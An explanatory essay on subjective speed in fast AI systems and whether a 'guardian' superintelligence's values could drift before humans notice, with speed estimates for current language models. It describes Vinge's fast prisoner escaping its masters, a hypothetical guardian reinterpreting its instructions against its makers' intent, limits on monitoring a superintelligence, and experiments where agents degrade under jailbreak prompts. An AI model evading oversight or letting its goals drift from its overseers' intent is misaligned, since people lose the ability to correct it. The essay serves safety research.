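# Subjective speed in fast AI minds and how quickly their values could drift

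## The argument that a fast guardian could drift unnoticed

A guardian superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human that people have given lasting power to protect humanity from catastrophe. No such system exists, but the idea comes up when people ask how humanity might survive once machines can outthink it. One worry is the guardian's speed, because a computer might run a mind much faster than a brain does. At a thousand times human speed, a guardian would do a thousand years' worth of human thinking in one year. During that time, its goals might drift away from what its makers intended, and they might find out too late to do anything about it.

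The main reason to want a guardian is that some dangers may move too quickly, or come from too many places, for governments to handle. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, AI that accelerates research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and with it new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and a run of decisions that are hard to reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, gave another reason in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He did not expect regulation to hold back dangerous AI for ever, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". In one of his scenarios, a well-meaning international consortium controls the physical hazards of nanotechnology, but the tiny and very powerful computers that come with it spread anyway,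 and somebody uses them to build a hostile AI by brute force.

A benevolent superintelligence already in place might stop that person, but its power would have to last because the next attempt could come at any time. Its values matter so much because its power would last. Voters can remove a bad government, but they may be unable to remove a guardian strong enough to do its job.

### Change of plan, drift and improvement

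Value drift is a change over time in what an agent aims at, away from the values it was given. It counts as drift even if the change is an improvement.

Suppose a guardian's makers tell it to protect people. Early on, the guardian scans everyone's brain and stores the scans so that it can restore anyone who dies in an accident. (Running such a scan on a computer is called whole brain emulation, or uploading. Nobody can do it for a human being.) The guardian still has its original goal and has only changed its plan for achieving it. If it learned that the scans could never restore anybody, it would delete them and try something else.

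Later the guardian starts to count the stored copies as people and protects them for their own sake. If the archive held more "people" than a city, it might reinforce the archive first, and it might see no great loss in a death as long as the copy survived. The makers never asked for this. The guardian's aims have drifted even though the wording of its instruction has not changed, so anyone who checked only the wording would find nothing wrong.

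The guardian could get there by steps that a thoughtful person might also take. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. A guardian that accepted this would owe a running copy as much as it owed the original. A stored copy is not running and has no experience, so the principle alone does not cover it. But the guardian might reason that a person under deep anaesthesia has no experience either, and nobody thinks the surgeon is operating on a thing, so a copy that could be woken should be no different.

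That chain of thought is a case of reflection, in which an agent reasons about its own values and what they imply without new evidence from outside. If the guardian had instead woken a few copies and found that they talked and grieved like their originals, it would have been learning. Both reflection and learning can change what the guardian aims at, and the practical effect could be large. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that digital minds could copy themselves with a doubling time of minutes or hours. Once the guardian counts copies among those it protects, living humans could soon be a tiny minority of them.

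The guardian may be right, though, that stored copies matter as much as sleeping people, and its makers may have been wrong to leave them out. In that case its aims have improved morally, but they have still drifted, because they differ from the aims its makers gave it. Judging whether they have improved means comparing them with the correct aims, and the guardian and its makers may by now disagree about what those are.

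### Where the sped-up mind comes from

The writers who made the idea of a sped-up mind familiar mostly used it for purposes other than arguing about drift. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used it to argue that physical confinement would fail even against a mind that was merely faster than ours. He was responding to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had proposed that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them, physically or with built-in rules, and examining what came out. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also led to escape.

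Vinge called such a mind "weak superhumanity" (Bostrom and Yudkowsky later cite the term as "weak superintelligence"). He wrote that it would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but did not say why. At that speed, a few weeks is tens of thousands of years of thinking. He thought the more important case was "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs from ours in kind and not only in speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

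Vinge came much closer to discussing drift at the end of the essay, where he wrote about immortality. He thought that a mind whose capacity never increases cannot live forever, because within some thousands of years it would be more like a "repeating tape loop" than a person. It would have to grow to go on, and he asked how much "fellow-feeling" a mind that had grown that much could still have for the self it started as. He was writing about minds that live for a very long time, and he did not return to the fast prisoner there. But the two passages can be connected by arithmetic, since a mind running at a million times human speed would do three thousand years of thinking in about 26 hours.

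Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also uses the million-fold speed-up, to show how soon a fast AI could gain physical power. He sketched a route by which an AI that can predict how proteins fold might build its own nanotechnology within about a week, most of it spent waiting for deliveries. By his figure, that week would be 19,500 years of subjective time for the AI. Subjective time is calendar time multiplied by the speed-up. It measures how much thinking is done and doesn't imply that the machine is conscious, a question that Bostrom's essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* also leaves open for superintelligence. After that week, events would run at the AI's pace unless it chose otherwise. Yudkowsky concluded that people must get the AI's goals right before they switch it on.

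He wrote in Bostrom and Cirkovic that an AI that wants to modify itself so that it is no longer friendly has already failed when it forms that intention, so the mistake lies with its designer. He did not discuss there the different case of a value that starts out sound and erodes over centuries of thought.

In their joint paper, Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave the physical reasoning for a millionfold speedup. The fastest observed neurons fire a thousand times per second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about a half-millionth of the speed of light. They argued that it should therefore be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times faster without shrinking it or rewriting its software. Such a mind would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours. How fast actual AI systems think is a separate question,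 and *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that comparing neurons with chip frequencies is misleading. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used subjective time to raise ethical questions, such as whether a court should measure an uploaded criminal's four-year sentence in the prisoner's subjective time, in which case it might be over in a couple of days, or in the court's time, in which case the prisoner might experience millennia.

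The term now in use, speed superintelligence, comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and means a system that does what a human mind can do, only faster. The book also describes two other forms, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises as collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller intellects that work together, and quality superintelligence, which can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. A passage from the book, quoted by a blogger, Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, describes an emulated brain running at ten thousand times human speed. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times human speed, the emulation could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

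Bostrom used the thousand years as a measure of output, and in this passage he doesn't discuss how that much time might change the mind doing the work.

### The argument in four premises

The argument about drift combines three ideas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a fast mind that could do centuries of thinking in a short time. Vinge imagines a mind confined to a house by masters who think far more slowly than it does. He also doubts whether a mind that has grown for long enough would still care for what it once was.

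1. The guardian thinks far faster than humans do.
2. Its thinking includes learning and reflection that can change its values.
3. The amount of change grows with the thinking done, not with calendar time.
4. Humans notice changes and respond to them on calendar time.

Therefore a large drift could be complete before humans can act.

A little algebra shows how the premises work on each other. Let k be the speed-up factor, the number of years of human-speed thinking that the guardian does in one calendar year. Let L be the response lag, the calendar time in years from the start of a change to an effective human response. Let r be the amount by which the guardian's values change per year of subjective time. Then, in the simplest case, where r stays constant,

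drift before anyone responds = r × k × L.

Suppose a guardian makes one serious revision to its values per century of thinking, and humans need six months to respond. At human speed, it gets through a two-hundredth of a revision before they act, which is too little to worry about. At a thousand times human speed, it thinks for 500 years in those six months and makes five revisions. At a million times, it makes five thousand. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured r for a guardian. But a guardian could drift this way without being erratic or hiding anything, because even a modest r produces many revisions if k × L is large enough. The rate need not be constant either. Change might slow as the guardian settles its hard questions, or speed up as one revision leads to the next. The argument holds as long as enough change fits into k × L years of thinking.

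The first three premises are mainly about machines. The first compares machines with people, but the human side of the comparison hardly changes because, as Yudkowsky observed, our brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. The remaining question is about computing, namely how large k could be for a system able to do a guardian's job.

Yudkowsky's position bears most directly on the second premise. If designers can build an AI that does not want its values to change and prevents them from changing, then r is close to zero and speed is harmless. The guardian with the archive is a hard case for this position because it never intends to stop protecting people, but only thinks harder about who the people are. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view can answer that a proper design would have fixed the meaning of "people" as well as the wish to protect them. Much of the dispute is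 about whether anyone can do that.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to overlook. Some of what changes an agent's values comes from outside, such as a war, a new technology, or a generation that wants different things. These events happen at the world's pace however fast the guardian thinks, so if they cause most of the change in its values, a high k adds little drift. Vinge's tape loop raises another doubt: a fast mind of fixed capacity might run out of new thoughts and spend its later centuries repeating old ones, without its values changing. However, his growing mind, which looks back without fellow-feeling for its earlier self, suggests that more thinking could change a mind's values.

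The fourth premise is about people and their institutions. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that human control may be too slow for fast machines. A physical comparison in Yudkowsky's chapter fits this premise well, though he used it for growth in intelligence. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in 1942, its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to let it run for 28 minutes under control. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons come out about ten seconds after the fission that produces them. If the reaction had not needed those late neutrons, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same multiplication factor.

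Even so, the fourth premise is partly about machines. How soon people notice drift depends on what the guardian lets them see, and Yudkowsky warned designers not to assume that they could monitor a superintelligence against its will. Designers might also use other fast machines to watch the guardian. That could raise an alarm sooner, but people would still have to judge at human speed whether the alarm was right, or leave that to the watching machines, whose own values could also drift.

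## What subjective speed measures and how high it can go

The more thinking it takes for a guardian's values to drift, the faster it would have to think for them to drift within a given time. A guardian that thinks 50 times as fast as a person (a speed-up factor k of 50) would do 50 years of thinking in one year. Dividing the years of thinking by k gives the calendar time they take. The table does this for a thousand years of thinking, and its last column shows how much thinking fits into six months, the response lag in the earlier example.

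| k | Calendar time for 1,000 subjective years | Subjective time in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 100 years | 5 years |
| 50 | 20 years | 25 years |
| 100 | 10 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 500 years |
| 10,000 | 36.5 days | 5,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8 hours | 500,000 years |

An AI needs a k in the hundreds or higher to do millennia of thinking within a few years. For example, two thousand years of thinking in five calendar years requires a k of 400. At k = 10, the same thinking would take two centuries, which would give people plenty of time to notice a problem. Values of k between these two are harder to dismiss, because drift may not take millennia. A person's values can change a good deal between the ages of 20 and 70, and at k = 100, fifty years of thinking take six months.

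### Ways of measuring k

The speed-up factor, k, is clearest for an emulated brain. The computer would calculate the state of the brain's neurons from one moment to the next. If it simulated 1,000 seconds of brain activity in one second, k would be 1,000.

An emulation's subjective speed, k, depends on how many operations per second the computer does compared with a brain, not on the clock rate of its chips. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. If the upper figure is right, a machine that does 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second would run an emulation at k = 1, even though its chips cycle about a million times as fast as the fastest neurons fire. The chips need that speed because a few of them must simulate billions of neurons. To reach k = 1,000, the machine would have to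 do 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.

Clock rate misleads in a different way for a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word and averages about three quarters of a word in English. For every token, the hardware has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, from memory. Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip when GPT-4 came out in 2023, ticks about 1.4 billion times a second and can read about 2,000 gigabytes a second. A model with 175 billion parameters takes up 175 gigabytes at one byte each. That is too much for one chip, but if several chips each hold a share and work in turn, reading the whole model takes a little under a tenth of a second. The model therefore writes about twelve tokens a second, with more than a hundred million clock ticks per token.

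Clock rate is a poor measure of subjective speed because a chip can tick at the same rate whether or not it is running a mind. A language model writes nothing between requests, so its k is zero during that time. An emulation left running with nothing to do would be more like a bored person whose mind wanders, and its k would fall to zero only if someone paused it. The amount of thinking a system does in a year is its speed while thinking multiplied by the share of the year it spends thinking. A guardian that runs at k = 100 for a tenth of the time does ten years of thinking in a year.

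Words per minute and the time to finish a task are better measures for a language model, but they can give very different results for the same piece of work. Willison (2026) asked a model hosted by Nvidia to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and it returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 tokens a second. The model worked at about 65 times human speed if people think in words at 380 a minute, but at about 800 times human speed if a person would have needed an hour to write the code for the drawing by hand.

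The time taken to finish a task includes mistakes and delays, but it depends heavily on the task. A pocket calculator has an enormous k for long division, but that is no reason to worry about its values. The relevant task for a guardian is thinking about what it ought to protect, which has no definite end and so can't be timed to completion. Words per minute is therefore the most practical measure, though a crude one.

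Measuring an AI's subjective speed requires a human rate for comparison, and the choice makes a big difference. People speak at about 160 words a minute and read at about 300. Silent thinking is harder to time because much of it comes in fragments. One measurement put it at about 380 words a minute if only the fragments count, and at about 4,200 if each fragment is expanded into the full sentence it stands for. The fastest of these rates is about 26 times the slowest, so two people could disagree about the same AI's subjective speed by that factor.

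Converted to tokens, clipped thought runs at about 8.4 a second and expanded thought at about 93. The lower rate gives the higher k, which favours the argument about drift. Both comparisons are rough. Language models tend to be wordy, so each of their words may express less thought than a person's. But some of what they write is finished code or careful argument, which takes people much longer to produce than the same number of words of thought.

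### What insiders and outsiders would notice

Speed is always relative to something. Sandberg points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. Hutter considers a virtual world of uploaded human minds. If its owners add computing power and use it to speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing. If they can see our world, Hutter writes, we would look slower to them "but not dumber".

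People outside the virtual world would soon be unable to follow it. Hutter expects that they could record it for a while and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further and further behind. At k = 1,000, one day of recording would take 2.7 years to play back at normal human speed. Eventually their equipment would fail to keep up, and they would be left with coarse statistics, much as a physicist can know the temperature of a gas without following its molecules. Hutter doubts that they would still recognise what they were watching as intelligence, partly because a society with a lot of information to store has good reason to compress it, and perfectly compressed information looks the same as random noise.

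A guardian differs from the inhabitants of this world because its job is to look after ours, which does not speed up with it. Hutter also considers the case where only the agent speeds up. It then gets less information per hour of its own time but has longer to think about each observation. He calls such an agent more reflective and expects its decisions to improve, although he suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

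The shortage would be severe. At k = 1,000, a daily newspaper would arrive once every 2.7 subjective years. At k = 1,000,000, the guardian would wait eleven and a half subjective days for someone to take one second to say "yes". It could fill the time with other conversations and sensors, but there are only so many people to talk to, and much of what they said would be repetition. The higher k goes, the more of the guardian's thinking would have to be reflection on things it already knew rather than learning.

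### One long chain of thought or many short ones

A guardian could also get more thinking done by making copies of itself. A million copies working at human speed for one day do about 2,700 years of work, but none of them follows a chain of thought for longer than a day. The speed-up factor k applies to a single chain, so adding copies doesn't raise it.

Parallel thinking, which many copies do at the same time, differs from serial thinking, in which each step builds on the one before. Sandberg illustrates the difference with two calculations. The first is adding up a long list of numbers, which is easy to divide among processors. One processor needs seven additions in a row to sum eight numbers, but four processors can finish in three rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two. With enough processors, a million numbers take twenty rounds instead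 of nearly a million steps. The second is working out how three planets move under each other's gravity. Each position depends on the previous one, so extra processors have to wait.

The longest run of steps that have to wait for each other is the critical path, and no number of processors can finish the job in less time than that path takes. Amdahl's law puts a figure on it. If a share s of the work is serial and N processors divide the rest between them, the work goes faster by a factor of

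1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

With s = 0.1, ten processors make the job about five times as fast. A million make it almost ten times as fast, and adding more can't raise the speedup above ten.

Nobody has measured s for reflection about values, but it is unlikely to be zero. The guardian with the archive had to accept that running copies count before it asked about stored ones, and it had to ask about those before it had a reason to protect the archive first. A thousand copies could not have started the last step until one of them had finished the second. But they could have tried a thousand different second steps and all adopted the one that seemed most convincing. If most human reflection goes into dead ends, copies could save a lot of time by exploring them in parallel.

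Copies could also influence each other. According to Hutter, if the owners of the virtual world use their extra computing power to add inhabitants without speeding anyone up, the larger society may come up with more inventions per year. He adds that there seems to be no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. A large population of copies might therefore change its shared values quickly through argument or fashion even at k = 1, and the simple formula for drift would not account for this.

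A 2023 forecast of language models in 2030 estimated serial and parallel thinking separately. At the time, GPT-4 wrote at roughly the human rate for clipped thought. The forecast's central guess was that models in 2030 would write five times as fast as people think, with a middle range from half human speed to twenty times. The forecast gains from parallel work were far larger. The computing power used to train the model would be enough to run it for 1.8 million years of human-speed work, for example as 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed for 2.4 months.

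It also described a way to run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. Engineers can split each step of the model's calculation across many chips working in parallel, so the hardware for n³ ordinary copies can run a single copy n² times as fast. With n = 5, the hardware for 125 copies at five times human speed can instead run one copy at 125 times human speed. Total output falls to a fifth, from 625 years of thinking per year to 125, but the longest chain of thought that fits into a year grows from 5 years to 125.

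### How fast present systems write

Language models have become much faster since then, mainly through special hardware. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* reported more than 1,000 tokens per second for a small programming model running on chips from Cerebras, which specialises in fast AI hardware. Nine days later, Willison quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying the model ran at over 1,200 tokens per second.

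Larger models followed in August, when OpenAI offered a few customers GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company called its most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). In October, International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Climb to $237* reported an Ultrafast mode for the newer GPT-6 Astra that was up to eight times as fast as the standard mode. Artificial Analysis, which measures the performance of AI models, gives 54 tokens per second for Astra at its highest setting. If that is also its standard speed, Ultrafast mode would reach up to about 430 tokens per second.

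The highest speed comes from a much weaker model. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, claims 17,000 tokens per second per user for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on its own chip, which has the model built into its circuits. Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the chip as a technology demonstrator. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on several such chips.

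The table converts these speeds into values of k, first relative to clipped thought at 8.4 tokens a second and then relative to expanded thought at 93. The last column uses the value for clipped thought.

| System | Tokens per second | k, clipped thought | k, expanded thought | Calendar time for 1,000 subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (April 2023) | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | about 1,000 years |
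| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 54 | 6 | 0.6 | about 156 years |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to about 430 | 51 | 5 | 20 years |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 89 | 8 | 11 years |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 142 | 13 | 7 years |
| DeepSeek R1 on Taalas chips (simulated) | 12,000 | 1,420 | 129 | 8 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 2,010 | 182 | 6 months |

At 54 tokens a second, Astra is already faster than the forecast's central guess for 2030, and the Ultrafast modes are well above the top of its middle range. They are still too slow to fit millennia of thinking into years, which would require running hundreds of times as fast as a person. Measured against expanded thought, the fastest large model in service is only about eight times as fast as a person, so it would need more than a century to do a thousand years of thinking.

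The Ultrafast figures are also maximum speeds. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement does not show how many requests reach the top speed. Speeds can also fall after launch. One version of GPT-4 wrote about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release and later only about 1,200.

Writing faster shortens only part of a job. OpenAI estimated how long Codex-Spark takes to finish a task by adding up the time spent reading the input, writing the output, running tools and waiting on the network. Suppose a programming job takes an hour, with 40 minutes of writing and 20 minutes of running tests. If the model writes 14 times as fast, the writing takes about three minutes, but the tests still take 20. The whole job then takes about 23 minutes, which is only 2.6 times as fast.

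A model that is only thinking about its values has no tests to wait for, so if it writes 14 times as fast, it reflects nearly 14 times as fast. A guardian's practical work might therefore speed up much less than its thinking about what the work is for.

### Speed and quality

A fast system that thinks badly isn't doing a thousand years of human thinking in any useful sense. Vinge made this point with his example of a dog's mind run at high speed, and the same doubt applies to the smaller models in the table. Llama 3.1 8B could write a library of text about whether stored copies are people without producing one argument that would persuade a more capable mind.

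Larger models tend to be more capable but slower. They need more calculation and have to move more data, as Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*. In tests of Pythia, an open family of models of many sizes, a model with 70 million parameters wrote almost 32,000 tokens a minute, while one with 12 billion wrote about 1,800 on the same kind of chip. A model ten times the size ran at about a quarter of the speed. Codex-Spark is fast partly because it is smaller than the model it came from. OpenAI also set it to make small edits and to run tests only if the user asks.

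Er claims that GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode avoids this trade-off, with no loss of quality. The claim comes from Cerebras, which supplies the hardware, and Diario TI wanted independent measurements before accepting it. It is still plausible, because better hardware can run the same model faster without changing what it writes. The trade-off is then between speed and the number of users who can be served. OpenAI limited the preview to selected customers and said it would widen access as capacity grew. A guardian's makers would face the same choice between one very fast mind and many slower ones.

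Taalas's chip is fast because the model's parameters are built into its circuits, but this also means nobody can rewrite them. According to Kaitchup, developers can still add small adapters, which are extra sets of parameters that adjust how the model behaves. A guardian built this way could think very fast, but its values could change only through an adapter or through notes it wrote and read back to itself. Some methods that raise k may therefore make it harder to change a model's values by rewriting its original parameters.

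Speed can also make up for some lack of quality. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests running ten fast copies of a small model and keeping the best answer, which might match a model ten times as large. The essay also mentions a robot hand that beats people at rock-paper-scissors. A camera sees which shape the opponent's hand is making and the robot responds before the throw is over, so it needs no insight into its opponent.

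The same essay lists ten ways to make language models even faster, including shorter trains of thought, more specialised chips and programming languages that need fewer tokens. It suggests that all ten combined might cut the time for one programming task from the roughly 1.5 seconds it took a Cerebras system to about ten milliseconds, which is 150 times faster. That figure is a guess for one narrow task. Words per minute also wouldn't capture all of the gain, because a model that could express a whole program in a few tokens would finish sooner without writing any faster.

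### What physics allows

If AI systems design the computers they run on, k could keep rising. Hutter retells an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996, when computing speeds were doubling about every two years. Once AI researchers do the work, each doubling takes two years of their subjective time but also makes them faster, so the first takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. After ten doublings, k rises from 1 to about 1,000 in just under four years, and in theory it becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

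Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent an actual infinity. Chip manufacturing would probably slow the speedup much earlier, because faster thinking does not make a plant etch wafers any faster. If each doubling required a new generation of chips that took six months to manufacture, ten doublings would take at least five years, however quickly the AI designed the chips.

Sandberg's survey of the physical limits suggests that computers could still become much faster. The most basic limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer went into computing, it could do about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. But its matter would then resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so this limit is of little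 practical use in designing chips.

Machines made of ordinary matter have a much lower limit, about 10<sup>15</sup> changes of state per second. Above that, each change takes more energy than the chemical bonds holding the machine together, and the machine starts to break up. Sandberg estimated that the computers of 2018 were about a hundred thousand times below that limit. If engineers could close that whole gap in serial speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's k of 89 would become almost nine million. They probably couldn't, because faster switches don't help much when memory limits a model's speed.

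Sandberg also looked at how many operations per second a dollar buys. Even a cautious extrapolation gave a 95 per cent chance that this number would improve at least another hundred-thousandfold. However, cheaper operations mostly make it possible to run more copies, without making each copy faster.

The speed of light sets another limit, because the parts of a computer have to exchange signals. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and only 300 nanometres in a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), so a very fast computer has to be very small. A brain is about 15 centimetres across, and its fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across it in about a millisecond. An emulation at k = 1,000,000 would have to do the same in a nanosecond, which is possible in a machine the size of a brain. In a data centre 300 metres long, a signal through optical fibre needs about 1.4 microseconds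 to travel from one end to the other. If the emulation were spread over the whole building and its parts had to exchange signals as often as the parts of a brain do, k could not go much above 700.

The guardian also has to see and act. According to Sandberg, the world is "dim and noisy" to a fast sensor. A camera that takes a thousand times as many pictures per second collects a thousandth of the light in each, and at high enough speeds random variation in the light obscures the image. Physical movement is also slow. A mind at k = 1,000 would wait almost 17 minutes of its own time for a robot arm that takes one second to catch a falling cup. Small actuators respond faster, but they have to be close to the computer and are of little use for stopping a war.

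A guardian for the whole planet would probably need computers in many places. A signal through fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, which at k = 1,000,000 is more than a day of subjective time each way. The AI at each site would do a lot of thinking before a message from another site could arrive. Sandberg compares such systems to an empire, which cannot hold together if a rebellious province has time to build an army before the capital's troops arrive.

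## Which value changes speed up with thinking

A guardian that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person won't necessarily change its values a thousand times as fast. The argument about drift depends on the assumptions that thinking can change a guardian's values and that more thinking produces more change. Both assumptions fit some causes of change better than others.

### Three clocks

Evidence from the outside world doesn't arrive faster when an AI thinks faster. Suppose the guardian with the archive of brain scans wants to know whether people regard their stored copies as relatives or as backups. It can ask, but people will take as long as ever to answer, and public opinion may take a generation to settle.

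Reflection and simulated experience both follow the thinking clock, which measures subjective time. For example, the guardian might simulate a town whose council deletes old scans, and watch how the inhabitants react over a century. A faster computer gets through that century sooner. But the inhabitants behave as the guardian expects people to behave, so if it misunderstands people, the simulation will contain the same mistake.

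Retraining and self-modification follow the update clock, which counts changes to the system itself. Values can move quickly on this clock in present language models. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested models at regular points during their training with 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used another model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The first stage of this training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on real conversations between people and chatbots raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. The same model fine-tuned on a set of artificial tasks hardly became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose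 by 15 points.

Preference optimisation, a later stage of training, rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Bhatia and colleagues found that it usually changed the models' values little, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. In all these cases the examples and the training method changed the model, not its speed of thought.

The update clock can follow either the calendar or the AI's thinking. Updates follow the calendar if a company retrains its model twice a year, but they follow the AI's thinking if a guardian can rewrite itself whenever it reaches a conclusion. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which clock is behind a change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports how several chatbots scored the same political items over 25 days. The scores from Mistral's chatbot drifted further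 and further from their starting point, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. Someone who saw only the average drift might have mistaken it for a gradual change of mind.

Thinking has a lasting effect on a system's values only if the system keeps its conclusions. A language model without a memory starts each conversation as if it had never thought about the subject. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models don't learn while in use, but agents built from them do, and the agents' memories can drift. A guardian would need a memory to do its job, so its reflections could build on each other for centuries of subjective time.

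### Whether a guardian would let its values change

Yudkowsky's view that a well-designed AI would protect its own values has some mathematical support. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares agents that can rewrite themselves. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees how a rewritten version of itself would behave. It makes only safe modifications, because a successor with different goals would serve its present goals badly. An "ignorant" agent doesn't foresee how a rewrite would change its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid a harmful one. A "hedonistic" agent wants to be satisfied, which it can achieve most easily by adopting goals that rate every situation as perfect.

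The reassuring result for the realistic agent depends on the agent choosing well every time. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents with four kinds of flaw. Misalignment did not grow over time in agents whose goals differed slightly from human values, who had an inaccurate picture of their environment, or who discounted the future at the wrong rate. But if an agent sometimes failed to choose the best action, its misalignment could grow exponentially. For example, a bad modification might leave the agent worse at choosing the next one. If misalignment doubled with every hundred modifications, it would be about a thousand times as large after a thousand of them.

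These results don't settle the case of the guardian with the archive. A realistic agent protects its goal as it currently understands it, so if its idea of "people" shifts slightly, it will protect the shifted version from then on.

### The bottleneck objection

A sceptic can accept that thinking changes values and still doubt that a fast guardian's values would change much, because it would soon work through everything it knew and then have to wait for new information. Sandberg expects that when computing is fast, the slow arrival of information will usually limit decisions more than computing speed does. An agent can decide earlier, but only on less evidence. He notes a similar problem in software testing, where a program that interacts with people may run for a long time between failures, even if it is very fast internally, because the people set the pace at which its errors appear.

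This objection would be decisive if values changed only in response to evidence. The guardian might learn all it could from Monday's events by Monday evening, and then have no reason to revise its values until Tuesday.

An ideal reasoner would be in that position, because it would already know everything that follows from its beliefs and only new evidence could change its mind. Real minds have to work out the consequences of what they believe, which can take a very long time. Mathematicians are still proving new theorems from Euclid's axioms, which are more than two thousand years old. The guardian likewise got from patients under anaesthetic to stored copies without any new facts, by noticing that two things it already believed were hard to reconcile.

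Reflection can therefore continue after the data run out. Its returns may diminish, because the number of hard questions about what a person is may be limited. But a guardian could change its values a lot before settling them all.

A shortage of outside information could even make drift worse, because nothing would correct the guardian's mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make this case for groups of AI agents that train only on their own output. Let π* stand for the answers that people would consider safe, and let Θ<sub>t</sub> be the state of the agents after t rounds of training. Once the agents are cut off from people, they can learn about π* only from what they already contain. It follows that

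I(π*; Θ<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ I(π*; Θ<sub>t</sub>),

where I measures how much the agents' state reveals about the human standard. A photocopy of a photocopy can't recover detail that the first copy lost, for the same reason.

The inequality shows only that the agents cannot gain information about human values. They could still keep all they have, as they would if they copied themselves perfectly. To show that they would lose some, Wang and colleagues add that each round of training uses a limited sample of the agents' own answers. If a rare but safe kind of answer has a probability of one in a thousand, a sample of a thousand answers has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Wang and colleagues assume that an answer becomes less likely after a round with no examples of it or anything similar, so rare safe answers could disappear over many rounds. Losing them would be serious for a guardian,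 which might need an unusual answer only in an emergency.

The team also ran two systems of agents based on the language model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one system, agents learned from questions that other agents had written. Under prompts designed to get around its safety training, the harmfulness of its answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The other system, which stored summaries of the agents' conversations in a memory, lost its resistance to attack more slowly but its truthfulness more quickly. These results show that a closed system can get worse without any new data. They are weak evidence about a guardian, because the model was small, it gave harmful answers under attack from the start, and 20 rounds of training are very different from centuries of careful thought.

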